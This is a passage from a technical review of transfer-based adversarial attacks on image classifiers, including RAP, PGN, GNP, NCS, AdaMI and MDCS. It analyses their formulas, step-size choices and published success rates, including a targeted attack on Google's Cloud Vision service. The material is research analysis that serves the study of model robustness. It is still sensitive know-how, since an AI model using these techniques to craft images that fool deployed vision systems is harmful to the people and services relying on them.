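RAP cannot be solving the problem it states when *r* equals ε. Every permitted adversarial image is within ε of the clean image, so the box that the inner minimization searches always contains the clean image. The lowest loss in that box therefore cannot exceed the clean image's loss, which is close to zero if the surrogate classifies it confidently. An exact solver would then give every candidate a score near zero, and the choice between them would have little to do with how well they fool any classifier.

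RAP still works, and Qin and colleagues found that success generally rose with the radius, with 12 or 16 giving satisfactory results in most cases. The benefit probably comes from the procedure rather than the exact objective. At each iteration, RAP partly undoes the attack and takes the gradient at the resulting point, which may keep it from relying on a small region where only the surrogate makes a mistake.

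The evidence that the loss is flat around RAP's images is also rather indirect. Qin and colleagues plotted the loss as they moved the images along a random direction, and it changed less with RAP. But the change along a random direction is a poor guide to the change at the worst neighbour, judging by the factor of 700 above.

#### Results

The table averages the published figures over twelve pairs of surrogate and victim. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3 each served as the surrogate in turn, with the other three as victims. The targeted attacks maximized the raw score of the chosen class instead of using cross-entropy.

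| Goal | Base attack | Without RAP | With RAP | With late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | I-FGSM | 57.6% | 66.9% | 67.6% |
| Untargeted | MI-FGSM | 65.9% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| Untargeted | random resizing and padding | 75.6% | 86.4% | 87.5% |
| Targeted | MI-FGSM | 1.5% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Targeted | random resizing and padding | 16.6% | 23.3% | 27.3% |
| Targeted | momentum, translation and resizing | 22.9% | 32.7% | 37.9% |

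RAP improved nearly every untargeted pairing, though I-FGSM from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 fell from 53.7% to 53.0%. The late start made little difference to untargeted attacks but mattered more for targeted ones.

The targeted averages combine surrogates with very different success rates. With late-start RAP, the combination of momentum, translation and resizing reached 88.5% targeted success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, but only 13.4% from Inception v3 to the same victim. Transformers were also difficult to attack. A stronger combination, which mixes in parts of other images, fooled ViT-B/16 on 45.5% of images without RAP and 60.2% with it, but produced the chosen class on only 3.3% without RAP and 7.4% with it.

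Qin and colleagues also used this stronger combination, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, to attack Google's Cloud Vision service. The targeted attack succeeded on 232 of 500 images (46%) without RAP and 342 (68%) with it. The test was lenient, since an attack counted as a success if the target class, or one with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere among the ten labels the service returned.

### Penalizing the gradient norm

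Finding RAP's worst neighbour takes several gradients per iteration. Two attacks published in 2023 avoid the inner search by subtracting the gradient norm from the loss:

$$L(x) = J(x) - \lambda\,\|\nabla J(x)\|_2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To climb *L*, an attack needs its gradient. Write *g* for ∇*J*(*x*), *H* for the Hessian of *J* and *v* = *g*/‖*g*‖<sub>2</sub> for the uphill direction. By the chain rule,

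$$\nabla L(x) = g - \lambda\, H v$$

For a 299 by 299 image, *H* has about 72 billion entries. Fortunately, the attack needs only the product *Hv*, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in the direction *v*. A finite difference estimates this rate from the gradients at two nearby points. Taking the second point a small distance *h* downhill gives

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla J(x) - \nabla J(x - hv)}{h}$$

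Substituting this into ∇*L* and writing δ = λ/*h* gives

$$\nabla L(x) \approx (1-\delta)\,\nabla J(x) + \delta\,\nabla J(x - hv)$$

The penalty therefore amounts to a weighted mean of the gradient at the image and the gradient a small step downhill. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu et al., 2023) uses this update in its PGN (Penalizing Gradient Norm) attack, with δ = 0.5, which weights the two gradients equally.

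Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *GNP Attack*, took the second point uphill instead. With β = λ/*h*, this gives

$$\nabla L(x) \approx (1+\beta)\,\nabla J(x) - \beta\,\nabla J(x + hv)$$

The two versions agree when the gradient changes at a constant rate. Suppose the slope is 1.0 at the image, 1.3 a step downhill and 0.7 a step uphill. With δ = β = 0.5, both formulas give 1.15. The penalty strengthens the uphill push because the slope decreases in that direction. If the slopes downhill and uphill were 0.7 and 1.3, both formulas would give 0.85, a weaker push because the slope increases uphill.

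PGN and GNP respond differently to noise. PGN averages two gradients, which shrinks any independent noise in them to 71% of its size in one gradient, so it provides some smoothing in addition to the penalty. GNP subtracts one gradient from an enlarged copy of the other, which would almost double independent noise at its setting of β = 0.8.

#### GNP's results

Wu and colleagues tested GNP on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their models classified correctly, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten convolutional victims. Every attack ran for 100 iterations, so adding GNP doubled the number of gradient evaluations. These averages are calculated from the results for the individual victims:

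| Perturbation limit | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with GNP | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.7% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| 8/255 | 27.5% | 54.0% | 38.5% | 52.1% |
| 16/255 | 48.4% | 65.1% | 62.7% | 79.0% |

GNP raised success at every perturbation limit. Adding momentum to the GNP attack raised success by a further 8 points at the smallest limit and 14 at the largest, but lowered it by 2 points at 8/255. GNP also raised success against six defences by 11 to 14 points when added to random resizing and translation.

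Wu and colleagues report a surprisingly small step length *h* of 0.01, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If they divided the gradient by its l2 norm, as in the formula, the step on a 224 by 224 image is about 0.007 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. A gradient taken from so close by seems unlikely to double the success rate. As with NI-FGSM, the code may scale the gradient differently from the formula.

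### PGN's sampling

Ge and colleagues started from a stricter objective than the one above. They wanted to penalize the largest gradient norm anywhere in the neighbourhood, because an average could miss a sharp region. Finding the largest norm is impractical, so they used the norm at a randomly sampled neighbour instead. They also replaced the loss at the image with the loss at that neighbour, arguing that the two points are close together.

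At each step, PGN proceeds as follows:

1. It samples 20 neighbours, shifting every pixel value by a random amount of up to 3ε.
2. It computes the gradient at each neighbour.
3. It moves a short distance downhill from each neighbour, by a step of nominal size α, and computes a second gradient there.
4. It averages all 40 gradients, normalises the result and adds it to the momentum sum.

Ten steps of PGN take 400 gradient evaluations. The neighbours it samples can differ from the image by up to 3ε, which is 48 units when ε is 16. PGN therefore maximises a smoothed version of *L*, the average of the loss minus the penalty over a wide neighbourhood. Attack success peaked at a radius of 3ε on normally trained victims, but on adversarially trained ones it was still rising at 3ε and fell only beyond 4.5ε.

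Ge and colleagues tested PGN over ten random runs with Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101 as surrogates. The averages below exclude the surrogate.

| Attack | Three normally trained victims | Three adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.3% | 17.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 71.1% | 36.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.2% | 26.5% |
| RAP | 79.7% | 42.7% |
| PGN | 86.6% | 62.1% |

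PGN also did best on four transformers, with an average success rate of 57.0% using Inception v3 as the surrogate, against 44.5% for RAP and 36.1% for VMI-FGSM. With three surrogates together, it fooled the adversarially trained models 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 59% to 70% for RAP.

The comparison does not include GRA, which averaged 84.4% and 61.0% in its own paper on the same surrogates and victims. GRA has no explicit flatness term, but it came within about two points of PGN with about half as many gradients.

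#### Sampling or penalty?

Two of Ge and colleagues' side experiments, both with Inception v3 as the surrogate, help separate the effect of the penalty from that of the sampling. In one, they added the two-gradient average to existing attacks without sampling any neighbours. In the other, they kept the sampling but shrank the downhill step to almost zero. Because they held δ at 0.5, this also shrank λ and so removed the penalty.

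| Version | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.8% | 46.3% |
| Penalty without sampling | 56.4% | 53.3% |
| Sampling with almost no penalty | 85.3% | 85.0% |
| Full PGN | 91.6% | 90.6% |

The penalty added six or seven points whether or not the attack sampled neighbours, while sampling alone added 35 to 39. A very small step turns PGN into MI-FGSM with neighbourhood averaging. Ge and colleagues write that it turns PGN into MI-FGSM itself, but the 85% contradicts this. The averaging accounts for most of PGN's advantage.

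Against adversarially trained victims, the penalty without sampling improved MI-FGSM by only 0.1 to 2.5 points. PGN's large gains against them must also depend heavily on sampling, though Ge and colleagues did not test those victims with the smaller step.

The step-size experiment also shows that the printed algorithm can't be exactly what they ran. It divides the gradient by its l1 norm. As in NI-FGSM, this would make the step negligible, so shrinking it further would change nothing. Dividing by the mean absolute value fits the results much better.

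Ge and colleagues also compared the finite difference with the exact Hessian-vector product. In an I-FGSM test with Inception v3 as the surrogate, success on four normally trained victims averaged 30.1% without the penalty, 40.5% with the exact product and 39.2% with the finite difference. The approximation therefore lowered average success by only 1.3 percentage points. It took less than twice as long as plain I-FGSM and used no extra memory, while the exact version took nine times as long and used almost five times as much memory.

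### Neighbourhood conditional sampling

Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) introduced NCS, an attack based on the mean and spread of sampled losses, in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*. They later developed it under the name maximin expected flatness (MEF). The formulas and success rates below come from the 2024 version.

For *N* neighbours *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub>, with losses *J*<sub>1</sub> to *J*<sub>N</sub>, the score is

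$$L = \bar J - \lambda\,\sigma, \qquad \bar J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(J_i - \bar J)^2}$$

A high score requires neighbours with high and similar losses. Qiu and colleagues found that random neighbours soon had such similar losses that the spread no longer guided the attack. They therefore moved each neighbour to a worse point nearby, which turns the problem into

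$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\; \min_{\|x'_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \gamma}\; L(x'_1, \dots, x'_N)$$

The attack first samples each *x*<sub>i</sub> within 2ε (32 units) of the current image, then shifts it by γ = 0.15ε (2.4 units). The shift is small but coordinated across pixels. If the loss were linear, a 2.4-unit shift against the gradient's sign would change it about 50 times as much as a typical random shift of up to 32 units. This may be why success dropped sharply once γ reached 0.2ε.

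#### Reusing earlier gradients

Solving the inner problem directly would require another gradient for every neighbour. NCS avoids this by reusing the gradients it computed at earlier steps. Writing *g*<sub>t,i</sub> for the gradient at neighbour *i* in step *t*, the simple version is

$$x'_{t,i} = x_{t,i} - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t-1,i})$$

The previous gradient comes from a different random point, so reusing it works only if gradients in the region broadly agree. Qiu and colleagues report a high cosine similarity between the reused and true gradients, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues found near-zero similarity between the steps of an ordinary attack.

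The main experiments use a refined version, which Qiu and colleagues say approximates the true gradient better and transfers better:

$$x'_{t,i} = x_{t,i} - \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t-2,i} - g_{t-1,i})$$

This formula doesn't seem to minimize anything. At the attack's second step, *g*<sub>t−2,i</sub> is still zero, so the two minus signs cancel and each neighbour moves with the sign of the previous gradient, towards higher loss. At later steps, it moves along the newer gradient and against the older one. If the printed formula matches the code, NCS partly resembles gradient-guided sampling (GGS), which also moves neighbours in the direction of the previous gradient.

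#### The weight on the spread

The spread term seems to have almost no effect at the published settings. Differentiating the score with respect to one neighbour gives

$$\nabla_{x_i} L = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 - \lambda\,\frac{J_i - \bar J}{\sigma}\right]\nabla J(x_i)$$

The score's gradient is thus the usual average, except that neighbours with above-average loss count slightly less. Qiu and colleagues set λ = α/*T*, which is 0.0006 for α = 1.6/255 and ten steps. With 20 neighbours, no loss can be more than 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the weights differ from 1 by less than 0.3%. (If the code used α = 1.6 instead, typical weights would differ from 1 by about 16%.)

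At λ = 0.0006, NCS is practically MI-FGSM with the gradient averaged over neighbours shifted in a chosen direction. When Qiu and colleagues increased λ, the success rate fell on most victim models. The shift is therefore a more likely source of NCS's advantage than the penalty on spread.

#### RAP and PGN as special cases

Qiu and colleagues show that NCS reduces to RAP when *N* = 1 and γ equals the sampling radius. A single loss has no spread, so the objective contains only the loss value, and the inner problem searches for the worst point in a box the same size as RAP's. Their proof centres this box on the adversarial image, but NCS centres it on a random neighbour, so the match also requires that neighbour to be the image itself.

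They derive PGN's objective by setting γ = 0 and making the sampling radius small. Without the shift, the neighbours are purely random. In a small neighbourhood the loss is nearly linear, so the spread is proportional to the gradient norm, as in the formula near the start of this section. Subtracting λσ is then the same as penalizing the gradient norm. (Their proof includes an extra factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of pixel values, but λ can absorb it.)

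The derivation links the objectives more closely than it links the attacks used in practice. PGN samples neighbours up to 48 units away, which is not a small neighbourhood, and computes two gradients per neighbour, whereas NCS computes one.

#### Results

Qiu and colleagues compared NCS with PGN over ten random runs. Each average in the table covers six convolutional victim models and excludes the surrogate.

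| Surrogate | Victims | PGN | NCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Inception v3 | average of six | 86.7% | 89.3% |
| Inception v4 | average of six | 87.8% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet v2 | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | average of six | 90.3% | 93.6% |

NCS's 0.6-point lead from Inception v3 to Inception v4 is too small to mean much, since the standard deviations across runs were 0.4 and 0.8. Its eight-point lead from ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet v2 is clearly too large to be due to the random sampling. NCS was also ahead on ViT-B/16, by six points with Inception v3 as the surrogate and by four or five with ResNet-50.

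NCS achieved this with 20 gradients per step, compared with 40 for PGN. The claim that it surpasses PGN with half the computation is based on this difference and applies to PGN at its recommended settings, with 20 neighbours for each attack.

Results on defences were less consistent. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, NCS beat PGN by four to seven points on three adversarially trained victims. But both did worse than EMI-FGSM and RAP against randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. NCS succeeded 59.7% of the time and PGN 59.6%, compared with 71.8% for EMI-FGSM and 71.4% for RAP. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gap was larger, at 51.8% for NCS and 69.9% for EMI-FGSM. These results are somewhat surprising, because NCS and PGN are designed to survive changes to the image and might have been expected to do well against added noise.

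RAP's reported success rates differ sharply between papers. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, Qiu and colleagues measured 74.2% and Ge and colleagues 84.5%. On the three adversarially trained victims, Qiu and colleagues measured an average of 13.5% and Ge and colleagues 46.7%. The lower average is below the 18.5% that Ge and colleagues measured for MI-FGSM. The slightly different step sizes in the two papers seem unlikely to explain such a gap, so it is uncertain how RAP compares with the other attacks.

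The later version, MEF, ranks first among the gradient-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with PGN second. The benchmark uses ResNet-50 as its surrogate, the network on which NCS had its largest average lead over PGN in 2024.

### Reverse perturbations for several surrogates

RAP can attack several surrogates at once by averaging their outputs, but a single reverse perturbation then has to weaken the attack on all of them. That perturbation may restore one network's correct prediction while having little effect on another's. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with DRAP, a revision of RAP by a team that includes two of RAP's original authors.

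DRAP first assembles a set of surrogates that differ in which adversarial images fool them. It looks for diversity both between groups of models and within each group. A group can be, for example, one architecture with many settings of its weights. DRAP then computes a separate reverse perturbation for each surrogate and uses these perturbations to guide the adversarial image towards a region that is flat for the whole set.

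Tailoring the reverse perturbation to each surrogate makes the test stricter. Suppose a shared perturbation lowers the losses of two surrogates from 10 to 6 and from 10 to 8, for an average of 7. Separate perturbations might lower them to 4 and 5, for an average of 4.5. With exact minimization and the same radius, separate perturbations can never give a higher average than a shared one, because each surrogate could also use the shared perturbation. An image that keeps a high loss under DRAP's perturbations therefore has no low-loss neighbour within the search radius on any surrogate. The attack must search for a reverse perturbation on every surrogate, so its computation grows with the number of surrogates.

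## Step sizes, the sign function and the number of iterations

Variance tuning, neighbourhood sampling and searches for flat maxima change how an attack computes its update direction. Nearly all of these attacks then keep only the sign of that direction and move every pixel value by the same fixed amount. GRA is an exception because its steps shrink. Several researchers argue that attacks would transfer better if their steps shrank over time.

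### What the sign discards

For a single step on a linear loss, the sign of the gradient is the best possible direction. Over many steps, it hides whether a pixel's gradient is large or almost zero, and so whether the pixel still has far to go. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, show this by rewriting the update. Any non-zero number's sign is the number divided by its absolute value, so for a pixel value with gradient *g*<sub>i</sub>,

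$$\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i) = \frac{\alpha}{|g_i|}\, g_i$$

I-FGSM is gradient ascent with a separate step size, α/|*g*<sub>i</sub>|, for each pixel value. Gradient ascent with a constant step size slows down near a smooth peak because the gradient shrinks there. In I-FGSM the step size is inversely proportional to the gradient's magnitude, so the attack does not slow down. The same holds for MI-FGSM, with the momentum sum in place of the gradient.

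Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and equals −(*x* − 5)²/2, which peaks at 5 and has gradient 5 − *x*. Starting from 0 with α = 1.6, the sign attack moves to 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4, then alternates between 4.8 and 6.4. Rewritten as gradient ascent, the attack has a step size of α/|5 − *x*|, which is 0.32 at the start and 8 at 4.8. Gradient ascent with a constant step size of 0.5 moves to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 and converges to 5.

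A smaller α would reduce that oscillation, but with two pixels the sign can cause a failure that smaller steps don't fix. Take the loss −|*a* − *b*| − ½|*a* + *b*|, which is highest when both pixels are 0, and start from *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 with steps of 0.2. The gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), so the sign attack lowers *a* and raises *b* by equal amounts. Once *a* falls below *b*, the gradient becomes (0.5, −1.5) and the attack reverses, so the sum *a* + *b* stays at 3. The full gradient would lower *a* three times as fast as it raises *b*, but the sign discards that ratio. Tao and colleagues cite a proof that sign methods can fail to reach the optimum even on simple convex problems.

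They also plotted the step size of one randomly chosen pixel value and found that it fluctuated without any overall decline under both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM. They attribute this to gradients approaching zero as the attack nears a local optimum, which makes the step size increase sharply. This explanation is doubtful for many pixels, because the cross-entropy gradient tends to grow as the surrogate's confidence in the true class falls, and the perturbation limit can stop a pixel while its gradient is still large.

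*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks on unseen models, provides some visual evidence of oscillation. Its plots of targeted PGD attacks on ResNet-50 show paths that loop and cross, especially near the decision boundary. The paper links this to the fixed step size. The plots compress each path into two dimensions, which can distort distances, and they don't show whether the loops affected transfer.

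### More iterations, larger steps and other decay factors

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the victim, Tao and colleagues found that I-FGSM succeeded 37.1% of the time after 2 iterations but only 15.5% after 20. MI-FGSM also got worse with more iterations, though it was more stable. In 2017, Dong and colleagues had also seen I-FGSM decline.

Part of the decline may come from smaller perturbations. Tao and colleagues set α = ε/*T*, so two iterations take steps of 8 units and 20 iterations take steps of 0.8. If the signs were completely random, the average pixel would end 8 units from its original value after two iterations and 2.8 units after 20. Real signs are not completely random, but gradients from different steps of an attack have little in common. Qin and colleagues' I-FGSM attacks, by contrast, averaged 57.6% with 400 iterations and a fixed step of 2. The models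 differ, so this is only a hint that many iterations are less harmful when the steps don't shrink.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of iterations from one to 20, using VGG-16 as the surrogate and averaging success over the other models. I-FGSM became steadily worse. Most other attacks improved at first, and MI-FGSM with global momentum initialisation peaked at five iterations. VMI-FGSM was still improving at 20. Zhang and colleagues credit variance tuning with steadying the update direction, which would also let pixels keep moving the same way when each step is smaller. But VMI-FGSM's extra iterations take a lot of computation, about 21 gradient evaluations each.

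The best settings therefore differ widely between attacks. For a test on Google's image-recognition service, Zhang and colleagues chose two iterations for I-FGSM, five for MI-FGSM and 32 for VMI-FGSM. The customary ten iterations suit some attacks better than others, so using ten for all of them can make comparisons unfair.

They also varied the step size from 0.8 to 1.2 times ε/*T*. Larger steps helped several momentum attacks but hurt the patch-wise attack, which already takes enlarged steps. For the decay factor μ, they tried values from 0 to 2 and found that 1.0 or 1.2 worked best. With μ = 1.2, old gradients gain weight at each step, so by the tenth step the first gradient counts 5.2 times as much as the newest.

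### Scheduled steps

An attack can take large steps first and small ones later while keeping their sum at ε. Zhang and colleagues tried this because they took I-FGSM's decline as a sign that gradients near the clean image transfer best. Their schedules reduce the step size logarithmically, linearly, exponentially or as a power of the step number, without extra gradient evaluations. The table gives average success rates with ten steps, first with VGG-16 as the surrogate and then with ResNet-18.

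| Schedule | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 36.1% / 41.4% | 55.6% / 62.1% | 69.5% / 76.5% |
| Logarithmic | 35.9% / 42.9% | 56.9% / 62.7% | 73.9% / 78.9% |
| Linear | 35.7% / 43.8% | 56.4% / 63.4% | 70.3% / 78.1% |
| Exponential | 37.8% / 42.9% | 59.9% / 62.9% | 71.1% / 75.1% |
| Power | 38.4% / 40.5% | 57.7% / 62.2% | 69.7% / 75.6% |

The gains are mostly small, and the best schedule depends on both the attack and the surrogate. The exponential schedule raised MI-FGSM's success by 4.3 points with VGG-16 but by only 0.8 points with ResNet-18, and it lowered VMI-FGSM's success with ResNet-18. The logarithmic schedule was more dependable, especially for VMI-FGSM.

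The exponential schedule also helps to test whether small perturbations explain I-FGSM's decline. With ε = 16, its first step is about 10 units and its second about 4, so the perturbation stays large whatever the signs of the later steps. Yet on VGG-16, I-FGSM reached only 37.8% with this schedule, against 51.6% at its best constant-step setting. Perturbation size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The later gradients seem to hurt transfer even when the steps are small.

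Zhang and colleagues then proposed collecting more gradients near the clean image without shrinking the later steps. Their "dual example" is a second image that starts from the clean image plus random noise and moves by I-FGSM with *increasing* steps, so it stays near its starting point for longer. At each iteration, the attack computes the gradient only at the dual example and uses it to update both the dual example and the image that the attack will output.

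With one dual example, this takes the same ten gradient evaluations as I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. On VGG-16, it raised I-FGSM from 36.1% to between 39.3% and 50.6%, and MI-FGSM from 55.6% to between 56.1% and 61.5%, depending on the dual example's step schedule (one version used constant steps). Averaging over several dual examples raised I-FGSM to about 62%, but each one adds gradient evaluations.

### Adam-like updates and AdaMI

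Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks, adjusts the step size of each variable separately. It keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Unlike the gradient's sign, this ratio retains some information about how the gradient's size compares with earlier ones.

AI-FGTM added Adam's averages to a transfer attack and replaced the sign function with tanh. For large inputs, tanh is close to the sign, but it changes smoothly near zero, so small inputs produce small steps. AdaMSI-FGM instead replaced the sign with an adaptive step size and let the momentum factor vary during the attack. It has a proven convergence guarantee for convex problems.

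Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, built a similar attack, AdaMI, directly on MI-FGSM. It computes the momentum sum *g*<sub>t+1</sub> as usual, then keeps a running average of its square for each pixel value:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta\, v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t + \alpha_t\, \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}}\Big\}$$

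All operations apply to each pixel value separately, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 0, the denominator is practically |*g*<sub>t+1</sub>|, so the fraction becomes the sign and AdaMI becomes MI-FGSM, apart from the schedule of α<sub>t</sub>. With a larger β, the denominator also depends on earlier momentum sums. A pixel then changes by less than α<sub>t</sub> if its sum is shrinking, and can change by more if its sum is growing. Unlike Adam, which averages the squares of the gradients, AdaMI averages the squares of the momentum.

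With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, ε = 8/255 and ten iterations, MI-FGSM averaged 27.0% on seven victims and AdaMI 28.9%. A version with Adam's choice of squared gradients averaged 27.0%, the same as MI-FGSM. Adding AdaMI's scaling to other attacks gave these averages on a partly different set of seven victims, none of them adversarially trained:

| Base attack | Sign step | AdaMI scaling |
|---|---|---|
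| MI-FGSM | 29.2% | 31.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 30.1% | 31.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| EMI-FGSM | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| PGN | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| NCS | 52.3% | 54.3% |

Every average rose by at most two points, and by less than one for VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and PGN. The paper's figures for MI-FGSM and AdaMI on DenseNet-121 in one table are identical to those on VGG-16 in another, so at least one pair is probably wrong.

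AdaMI needs no extra gradients and took only slightly longer than MI-FGSM, at 23.8 seconds against 20.9. However, its images differed more from the clean ones. FID, which measures the statistical difference between two sets of images, rose from 30.3 to 34.6. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger perturbation within the same ε. The comparison also slightly favours AdaMI because Tao and colleagues chose β by a search that took transferability into account.

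### Steps that can only shrink

AdaMI's step size can still grow during an attack. A method from a 2026 paper by Tao and colleagues, monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes (MDCS), prevents this. It borrows from AMSGrad, which modifies Adam so that the denominator never shrinks, repairing a flaw in Adam's convergence proof.

The version based on MI-FGSM is called MDCS-MI. It starts with *x*<sub>0</sub> = *x*, zero momentum and a scaling factor *d* of 1 for every pixel value, then repeats three updates:

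$$m_{t+1} = \beta_t\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$d_{t,i} = \min\Big(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i}\Big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha_t\, d_t \odot m_{t+1}\big\}$$

The first update is MI-FGSM's momentum sum, with β<sub>t</sub> in place of μ. The second lowers a pixel's scaling factor whenever the size of its momentum reaches a new maximum above 1, and never raises it. The third multiplies the momentum by this factor and moves the image. If the minimum in the second update were replaced by 1/|*m*|, the result would be MI-FGSM.

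Suppose a pixel's momentum sums are 2, 4, 1 and −2 over four iterations. MI-FGSM moves the pixel up by α three times and then down by α. In MDCS-MI, *d* falls to 1/2 at the first iteration and to 1/4 at the second, where it stays, so the pixel moves up by α, α and α/4, then down by α/2. A pixel takes a full step only when its momentum is the largest so far in magnitude, and a weak or newly reversed sum produces a smaller move.

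As in NI-FGSM, the printed l1 normalisation makes the momentum entries tiny, so the scaling factor would almost never fall below 1 and each step would move a typical pixel by less than a thousandth of a unit. The experiments must have used a different scale. Dividing by the mean absolute value would make the rule work as intended.

#### The convergence theorem

The theorem assumes that the loss *J* is concave over the permitted box and that its gradients are bounded. It also makes the momentum factor and the base step decrease, with β<sub>t</sub> = βλ<sup>t−1</sup> and α<sub>t</sub> = γ/√*t*, where λ is below 1. If *x*\* is the best image in the box, then

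$$J(x^*) - J(\bar x_T) \le O\big(1/\sqrt{T}\big), \qquad \bar x_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

The gap in surrogate loss between the best image and the average of the attack's images therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*, so quadrupling the number of iterations halves the bound. AdaMI's theorem has the same main assumptions and also concerns the averaged image.

The assumption of concavity is hard to defend, because a ReLU network's cross-entropy loss is convex within each region where the network is linear. Tao and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild because the box is small and a successful adversarial image has a higher loss than the clean one. But a higher loss doesn't imply concavity, since a convex function can rise too, as *x*² does between 0 and 1.

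The tested attack also differs from the one in the theorem because it outputs the last image instead of the average and keeps its base step constant at εγ/*T*. The bound covers only the surrogate's loss. With the experiments' settings of λ = β = 0.999, the proof has constants of about 1,000 and 1,000,000, which make the bound far too loose to be informative after ten iterations.

#### Gains over MI-FGSM and stronger attacks

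Tao and colleagues tested MDCS with ε = 16/255 and ten iterations. They combined it with MI-FGSM, MEF (the later version of NCS) and OPS, a 2025 attack that averages gradients over many random image transformations. The table averages results over six normally trained victims and excludes the surrogate.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | with MDCS | MEF | with MDCS | OPS | with MDCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
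| ResNet-50 | 35.2% | 39.4% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 95.6% | 96.5% |
| VGG-16 | 47.5% | 49.0% | 68.9% | 71.2% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.1% | 56.7% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 94.2% | 96.4% |

MDCS raised MI-FGSM's average by 1.5 to 4.6 points. The stronger attacks usually gained less, partly because OPS had little room to improve. MEF on ResNet-50 is an exception to the paper's claim that MDCS also improves other attacks. Its success rate rose slightly on the convolutional victims but fell from 65.3% to 58.7% on ViT-B/16. Against eight defences and adversarially trained networks, MDCS raised MI-FGSM's average only from 29.3% to 30.5%.

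The gains were larger in some attacks on image-text retrieval, where a model finds the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. With a convolutional version of CLIP as the surrogate and TCL as the victim, MDCS raised the success rate of SA-AET, a recent attack on such models, from 25.2% to 33.4% on one retrieval task.

The classification results don't show that decaying steps caused the improvement, because MDCS also used a larger base step. MI-FGSM moved each pixel by ε/*T*, or 1.6 units, whereas MDCS-MI started at two to four times that. Tao and colleagues found that MDCS-MI's success rate on Inception v3 rose as they increased γ from 0.25 and levelled off at around 47% once γ exceeded 2, although their main results give 41.3% for the same pair of models. Larger steps also helped several momentum attacks in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Running MI-FGSM with the same enlarged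 steps and clipping at ε would separate the two effects, but the published comparison runs MI-FGSM at its usual step size.

### Does faster convergence improve transfer?

Both papers led by Wei Tao treat poor convergence as a problem that limits transferability. Wang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their 2026 benchmark, but I-FGSM's poor transfer is an obvious difficulty for this view. The AdaMI experiments by Tao and colleagues include several other attacks that were designed to optimize well:

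| Attack | Success on the ResNet-34 surrogate | Average on seven victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 13.9% |
| APGD | 99.6% | 13.2% |
| AutoAttack | 99.6% | 12.8% |
| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 14.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 27.0% |
| AdaMI | 100.0% | 28.9% |

APGD adjusts its step size according to its progress, and AutoAttack combines APGD with other strong attacks. Both transferred slightly worse than I-FGSM. AdaGrad, which scales each pixel's gradient according to the size of its past gradients, has a convergence guarantee for concave losses that MI-FGSM lacks, yet it gained only one point over I-FGSM, while MI-FGSM gained 13. AutoAttack is a weaker test than APGD or AdaGrad of whether better optimization improves transfer, because its goal is to make the surrogate misclassify the image, which doesn't require the highest possible loss.

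AdaMI raised the surrogate's loss faster than MI-FGSM and transferred slightly better, by two points. But its scaling changed the perturbation as well as the speed, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Isolating the effect of convergence speed would require attacks that reach the same surrogate loss at different speeds, with perturbations of similar size.

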